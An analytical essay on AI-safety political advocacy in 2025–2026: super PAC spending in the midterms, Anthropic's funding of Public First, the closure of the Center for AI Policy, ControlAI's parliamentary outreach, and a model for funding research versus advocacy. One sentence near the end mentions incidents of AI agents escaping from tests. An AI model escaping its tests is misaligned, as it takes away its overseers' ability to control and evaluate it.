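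Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, offers some support for this: candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But that count combines the two industries, and most of the money on the losing side was crypto spending in Ohio. AI groups had spent only $81,000 in the Kansas Senate race and $171,000 in Iowa's. The count also includes an Alabama Republican whom Public First had helped in the primary.

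A national swing towards the Democrats explains much of the rest. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that they won control of Congress. Most Republicans in the closest races lost, regardless of which AI network had backed them. Wealthy donors with other priorities also did badly. Gioino (2026) reports in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* that Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy lost his own race in Ohio.

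The swing also makes Public First's best result less impressive. The group spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, the Republican incumbent in Colorado's 8th district, who lost to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who ran on regulating AI. But in a strong year for Democrats, Evans might have lost without that spending.

Of the 28 primary candidates Leading the Future had backed by early July, 25 had won, but many were favourites, as were many of Fairshake's. Some of the spending may still affect policy for years. In March the network spent $500,000 on Jessica Steinmann and $750,000 on Chris Gober, who both won Republican primaries for safe House seats in Texas. If they and other new members vote for preemption in 2027, the money may have helped, though Republicans who had no AI money behind them will probably vote for it too.

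Leading the Future also helped Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary in a North Carolina district that Axios expected to be safe. Guardrails Alliance, the committee that draws on technology workers and unions, spent $612,000 against her in the general election, and she lost. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

### Did counter-spending protect other lawmakers?

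Carson called Bores's loss a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". His network promises politicians that "no elected official will stand alone" when they support AI safeguards. Kovacevich dismissed this as spin from the losing side.

The filings give Carson's claim some support. Leading the Future had promised to oppose policymakers across the country, but all of the $8.2 million it spent opposing candidates went against Bores. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico in June that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale. It finished the election with just over $20 million, so it wasn't short of money.

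Public First's spending is only one possible reason. By June, AI was unpopular enough that an attack from the industry could help its target. The White House had become more interested in regulating the most advanced models, and OpenAI was supporting some stronger safety rules and distancing itself from Leading the Future. Carson credits his network's pressure for OpenAI's change, but OpenAI also faced the same public anger as everyone else. All of this happened within a few months, so we can't separate the effects using the spending record.

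The network also may not have had enough money to keep its promise a second time. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that Leading the Future's main committee had $31.5 million at the end of June. Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million in total, although their parent nonprofit may have had much more. Defending Bores had cost roughly $15 million. At that price, all the money Public First said it had raised would protect five lawmakers, while Leading the Future could attack nine or ten, at $8 million each, with the money reported in its filings. Public First can therefore afford to protect lawmakers only if the industry rarely attacks them.

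It is also unclear whether lawmakers feel safer. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, won his primary for the state Senate after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, and the FRONTIER Act gained sponsors from both parties a month after Bores lost. But Fiefia had shown his independence before Bores's loss, and the Act's sponsors may have been responding to events in AI. The 2027 state legislative sessions will provide better evidence. If the sponsors of strong safety bills are mostly people in safe seats or about to retire, fear of the industry's money is probably still influencing lawmakers.

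### Carrick Flynn and the FTX money

An earlier attempt to put an AI policy researcher in Congress went much worse. In 2022, the super PAC Protect Our Future spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy and had never held elected office, in a Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. Flynn got 18% of the vote and lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who got about 37%. Protect Our Future campaigned on preventing pandemics, and its main funder was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX. He was also a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many of AI safety's donors and staff have come from that movement.

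Flynn was a newcomer with few local allies, and his opponents criticized him over the billionaire who funded the ads. The same super PAC spent about $1 million that year supporting Valerie Foushee, then a state senator in North Carolina, who won. She had other wealthy supporters, but the contrast suggests that advertising works better for a candidate whom local voters and politicians already know.

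Bores was in a stronger position than Flynn because he already represented part of the district in the state Assembly. But he also relied on distant donors. In February, Manhattan accounted for only 16% of his donations, and City & State (2026) linked this to his background in technology and to effective altruism networks on the West Coast.

FTX collapsed six months after Flynn's defeat. Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had stolen customers' deposits and used more than $100 million of them for political donations, some made in colleagues' names. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Prosecutors had dropped a separate campaign-finance charge because of a dispute over his extradition, but another FTX executive, Ryan Salame, pleaded guilty to making illegal contributions. FTX's new managers asked politicians to return the money, and some AI safety groups that had taken Bankman-Fried's grants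 faced similar demands. A group that depends on one donor can lose both its funding and its reputation because of that donor's misconduct.

### Anthropic's money

Public First relies on Anthropic similarly, though less completely. The company gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Axios reported in June that Anthropic had given nothing more, so the rest of the $40 million in Gage's count must have come later. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections, and a spokesman for the group told CNBC that the first $20 million was for educating the public about AI policy.

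This condition limits the company's direct role in campaigns but does less to limit the effect of its money. If Anthropic pays for public education, Public First Action can spend more of its other donations on elections. Tax rules also bar a 501(c)(4) from making elections its main activity, so a group that spends $20 million on education can legally spend more on elections than it otherwise could. By the end of September, Public First Action had given $15.4 million to the PAC that supported Bores.

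Anthropic's staff also gave money without that condition. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that staff supplied about $3.15 million of the $3.41 million the super PAC raised between April and June, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei. Public First passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the same months.

Citation Needed notes that critics accuse Anthropic of supporting rules that would help its business. Anthropic already tests its models and publishes safety plans, so a law that made its rivals do the same would cost it relatively little. One counterargument is that such laws bind Anthropic too. California's and New York's safety laws mostly exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue, so they do little to protect a large company from small competitors. A rule can also benefit both a company and the public, as the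 ozone treaty did when it created a market for DuPont's substitutes.

The same suspicion applies to Leading the Future, whose main donors have large investments in AI and would benefit from lighter regulation. It has also not been fully open about its spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an Intercept investigation, says that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

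The charge against Anthropic would be stronger if Public First changed its position whenever the company did, and weaker if it supported a law that Anthropic opposed. Neither has clearly happened yet. Carson says employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X have also contributed, which could make the group more independent. But Public First Action doesn't publish a full list of its donors, so outsiders can't tell how well it would survive without Anthropic.

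## Should the next dollar or researcher go to research or to advocacy?

A donor who doesn't want to fund election campaigns could pay a researcher to work out what governments should do about AI, or an advocate to persuade them to do it. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a lobbying group, argued that the field had far too many researchers. His count supports spending more on advocacy unless research matters more than three times as much. But the records of CAIP and ControlAI, a British group, suggest that an advocate can win lawmakers' attention much more easily than their votes.

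### The case for more advocates

Green-Lowe's argument in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts, starts from the incentives of AI companies. A company that releases a model too early gets the profits and market share, while other people bear most of the harm if something goes wrong. Lawsuits don't correct this, because most injured people never sue and many who do settle for little. He thinks more research won't correct it either, because people already understand the incentives well enough. A government could change the incentives by making careless releases expensive, but someone has to persuade it to do so.

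He thinks the knowledge lawmakers lack is basic. In December 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Another official asked for material explaining what a data centre is. An advocate can answer such questions in conversation, without new research.

Green-Lowe ranks work by how many steps it is from changing companies' incentives. Passing a law is zero steps away, lobbying for it is one, drafting it is two, commenting on somebody's proposal is three, and general theory is four. Work at each step helps only if people one step closer use it, so an extra theorist is worth a lot if thousands of advocates can use the theory, and very little if only a few dozen can. He would like perhaps 10% to 20% of the field to draft policies and most of the rest to promote them.

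He counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, and classified people mainly by job title. For example, he counted a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and people with mixed jobs fractionally between the two groups. He included only people who seemed to support some regulation of AI.

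The count leaves out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors, and groups that mainly recruit people or raise money. It also leaves out British researchers, some of whom study American policy, and CAIP's own staff of ten. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Also missing are allies such as child-safety groups and musicians, who did much of the work of defeating the federal ban on state AI laws. Job titles can mislead, since many researchers also brief officials. If they all spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective at it as full-time advocates, the ratio would be a little under three. Green-Lowe shares his list only on request, so outsiders can't easily check how he sorted people.

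### What happened to the Center for AI Policy

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. It averaged about six full-time staff and never had more than ten. Its model bill would have required independent audits of the most advanced AI models and created a government office that could block a release if an audit was inadequate. The bill also covered liability, reporting of large chip sales, and emergency powers.

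By May 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and published 14 research papers. Green-Lowe says it met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. But at that rate, 406 meetings in just under two years would cover only about 50 people.

Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, such as one giving a safety office more power, but none of the bills passed. Green-Lowe didn't name the offices because that would break Washington's norms. CAIP was also the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. Endorsing a bill takes almost no effort, so the lack of other endorsers is decent evidence that the field was neglecting advocacy.

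In 2024 several donors gave CAIP six-figure sums after a half-hour call. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half. It needed about $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left when Green-Lowe appealed for donations in May. CAIP closed later that year. A former employee compiled internal documents for anyone who wants to start a successor.

Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund were among the funders that turned CAIP down. According to Green-Lowe, none of them offered a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective route, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't a good use of money. The former employee is more critical, saying CAIP hired too quickly, put people in the wrong jobs and lost two founding members after disagreements about its direction.

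Commenters on Green-Lowe's appeal suggested other reasons for CAIP's funding trouble. One suspected that Politico's stories about AI safety money had made donors nervous. Another thought that funders with ties to AI companies avoid groups that might slow the companies down. But Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded CAIP, and Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also lobbies for regulation. So CAIP's own weaknesses probably explain at least part of the trouble.

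### The case for caution

A bad research paper usually wastes only the money spent on it, while bad advocacy can make later laws harder to pass. One commenter on Green-Lowe's series gives Biden's 2023 executive order as an example. Safety advocates took their ideas to a Democratic administration, which adopted some of them, and Republicans then turned against a subject that had been fairly nonpartisan. Green-Lowe agrees that it was careless to push for an order that only one party supported, and says groups should insist on sponsors from both parties. The order's defenders reply that Congress seemed unlikely to act soon. Republicans were sponsoring the FRONTIER Act by July 2026, so the damage wasn't permanent, but that was almost three years after the order and followed several alarming incidents.

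Advocates can also get the wrong law passed. Green-Lowe focuses on Congress partly because it rarely repeals its own laws, but that also makes its mistakes last. He would let an agency update the technical thresholds, and his former colleague suggests expiry dates. These would help if a law used an outdated test, but much less if Congress passed a weak law that overrode stronger state ones, because an agency can't restore powers that Congress has taken from the states.

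A third worry is that a failed campaign will use up trust. Anton Leicht warns that if even California rejects a fairly modest bill, lawmakers elsewhere may decide the case for it is weak. Green-Lowe replies that companies employ enough lobbyists to notice any serious bill, so waiting only postpones the fight, and that advocates need practice to improve. He seems to have been right about California, because the veto of SB 1047 led to the expert report that helped SB 53 become law.

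The strongest argument for research is that it needs to be done before a policy window opens. Congress can ignore a subject for years and then want a bill within weeks, which leaves too little time to work out what the bill should contain. Whittlestone recommends preparing blueprints for regulation that isn't politically possible yet. She also suggests looking for policies that genuinely serve goals governments already have, such as protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks. The American chip controls show that early research can be valuable, but by the time the government acted, several of the researchers worked in the White House and could promote their ideas themselves.

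Green-Lowe accepts the need to prepare. Congress was alarmed about AI in spring 2023, and he thinks the field missed that opportunity because it had neither a concrete bill nor a network to support one. His series also describes "orphaned" policies, good ideas that researchers have published but nobody has developed or taken to lawmakers. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether existing research counts as preparation.

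Another commenter wanted funders to support both advocacy and technical AI safety work. The commenter said many people consider the technical work more promising because companies would willingly adopt a cheap solution, while advocates have to beat a very rich industry at lobbying. Green-Lowe answered that he had no complaint about technical research and was comparing advocacy only with governance research.

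### ControlAI's test of direct advocacy

ControlAI campaigns against the development of superintelligence, mostly by doing what Green-Lowe recommends. In December 2024 it began contacting British politicians it didn't know, asking them to meet and then to sign a public statement. The statement says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. By 5 May 2026, about three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* That is about 31 signatures per full-time staff member per year.

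lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged its recruitment to be among the fastest. They belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which they disclose, and ControlAI could comment on their draft. The comparison is also loose, because some campaigns asked for much more than others. About half the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting, but a politician who agrees to discuss human extinction with a stranger is probably more sympathetic than one who doesn't.

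Recruitment seems to have slowed. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*, which covers the period to January 2026, reports more than 110 British supporters. By late July the figure was only "more than 125", according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). The easiest people to persuade may have signed first. ControlAI was also growing elsewhere, and by March it had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026).

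A signature is a much smaller commitment than a vote. Of the 125 signatories in May, 32 belonged to devolved legislatures, such as the Scottish Parliament, and couldn't vote at Westminster. The other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so ControlAI had signatures from about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons.

Fewer politicians backed specific measures. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The government can easily defeat an amendment with so few backers. It defeated another amendment to the same bill, on a register of hostile states, by 258 votes to 151, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)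 Bill*. In November a parliamentary committee still listed the lack of a power to stop dangerous AI development or use as a gap in British policy.

In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had also drafted, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support of it. The government said the bill wasn't the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Backbenchers' bills rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

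The same letter asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. On 30 November he said he would, though he wants a deal on keeping humans in control of AI, which is much vaguer than a ban. ControlAI may have influenced his decision, but so may the AI Security Institute, which had also written to him, and a year of incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests.

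ControlAI has mostly reached politicians with little power over what becomes law. Backbenchers can embarrass a government, but ministers decide what goes into its bills. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI.

ControlAI's record does cast doubt on CAIP's decision not to ask for a ban on superintelligence. Green-Lowe says CAIP didn't ask because the idea met with blank stares in Congress and quickly ended meetings. ControlAI asked for a ban openly, and dozens of British lawmakers agreed. But British politicians may be more receptive, and by September 2026 AI was also more capable and more worrying than when CAIP was lobbying.

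### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a field's success is proportional to

R^a × A^b

Here R is the number of researchers, A is the number of advocates, and a and b are positive numbers for how much each kind of work matters. The formula is an illustration, and nobody has measured a or b. It multiplies the two terms because research achieves nothing if nobody promotes it, and advocates need a policy to promote.

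One more researcher raises success by a fraction of roughly a/R, and one more advocate raises it by roughly b/A. If both earn the same, a donor should keep moving money towards the one with the larger effect until

a/R = b/A, which means R/A = a/b

A 3-to-1 split is therefore best only if a is three times b. The table applies the formula to the 258 people in Green-Lowe's count.

| How much research matters compared with advocacy (a/b) | Best split, researchers to advocates | Value of one more advocate, in researchers, at the 2025 split |
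|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129 to 129 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 172 to 86 | 1.8 |
| 3.6 | 202 to 56 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 215 to 43 | 0.7 |

Green-Lowe could therefore be right about the next hire even if research matters twice as much as advocacy. Higher pay for advocates would weaken his case a little. If advocates cost 50% more to employ than researchers and both kinds of work matter equally, the best split is 1.5 researchers for each advocate.

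A deadline can change the answer a lot. Suppose a new researcher needs nine months to produce a usable proposal and a new advocate needs six months to build contacts (both figures are invented). If Congress will vote in a year, the researcher has three useful months and the advocate has six, which doubles the advocate's relative value. If the vote is three years away, they have 27 and 30 useful months, so the difference hardly matters. If it is four months away, neither will be ready, so the donor should pay experienced lobbyists to promote an existing proposal.

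A shortage of skilled advocates favours research. If the only people available are a quarter as effective as those already working, one more advocate is worth about 0.9 researchers even when a and b are equal. The formula assumes that every advocate helps at least slightly, but a clumsy one can do harm. It also leaves out opponents and allies, and treats every paper as equally useful.

The 2025 count is also out of date. Advocates for AI safety rules have had far more money since Public First launched than they had when CAIP closed, and Congress has moved from general reports on AI to detailed bills. The next dollar may now do the most good paying for someone who can draft and correct legal text, a job between research and lobbying.

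### Turning a researcher into an advocate

If the hypothetical researcher who wants AI developers to report serious accidents became a lobbyist, they would still understand AI and be able to find mistakes in a bill. They would probably lack contacts in Congress and practice at working out what lawmakers and their staff want. Green-Lowe thinks that about four hours of training can teach most people to avoid sounding partisan, but contacts take much longer to build. If the researcher earns $120,000 a year and needs six months to become useful, the change costs $60,000 in pay, and the papers they would have written are lost.

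A group could instead hire an experienced lobbyist and teach them about AI. Recruitment firms charge about 20% of a new employee's salary. In 2024 Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours on each hire and only about one hour raising a year's salary for them, so CAIP was then shorter of people than of money. Experienced lobbyists often have families and mortgages, and few will join a group that has only six months of funding.

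The former CAIP employee counted more than ten programmes that train AI safety researchers but none that trains people to go directly into advocacy. Some research institutes have begun to broaden their work. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes plans for a larger presence in Washington and for training that supports careers outside research and policy.

Researchers can also do some advocacy without changing jobs. Green-Lowe suggests that anyone who spends four weeks on a paper should spend another eight hours trying to get it to someone with the power to act on it. A researcher who enjoys this may be a good candidate for full-time advocacy.

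Advocacy can make a researcher less independent. A researcher who becomes a lobbyist for an incident-reporting bill will find it awkward to publish evidence that such laws don't work, and a sceptical senator will discount any research they do publish. They should therefore stop acting as a neutral reviewer of the bill. An organisation that does both research and lobbying could let its researchers publish without the lobbyists' approval. Hiding the advocacy would be worse. Green-Lowe criticises groups that worry about catastrophic AI risk but present themselves as general think tanks, since a politician who notices this has less reason to trust them.

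### Judging advocacy when most attempts fail

Suppose a funder supports 20 separate campaigns, each with a 5% chance of passing a law so valuable that one success would justify the cost of all 20. On average one campaign will succeed, but there is a 36% chance that none will (0.95 to the 20th power). Anyone who judged the funder only by laws passed would therefore often mistake good decisions for bad ones.

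In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue that funders should evaluate advocates more than individual campaigns. A tactic that worked last year may fail once opponents adapt to it, so a group's ability to understand politics and change its strategy predicts its future success better than its last result does. They recommend judging a whole set of grants together over a long period. They also think evaluators need political experience, because much of the evidence is about reputation and trust.

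By this standard, CAIP's 406 meetings are weak evidence because, as Green-Lowe himself points out, congressional offices will meet almost anyone once or twice. The three accepted edits are better evidence. A funder could have asked those offices in confidence whether they would call CAIP again and whether the edits mattered.

*An Activist View of AI Governance* blames funders for judging grants too informally and for employing mostly academic researchers. Funders can reasonably rely on a group's reputation, but it should be the group's reputation among the people it is trying to influence. If the third parties who advised against CAIP were other people in AI safety, they may have known little about what congressional staff thought of it.

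As with fellowships, funders could also ask advocacy groups for predictions, such as which lawmakers will sponsor a bill only with the group's help. A harder test for ControlAI would be how many of the MPs who signed its statement vote for an AI safety amendment when their party tells them not to.
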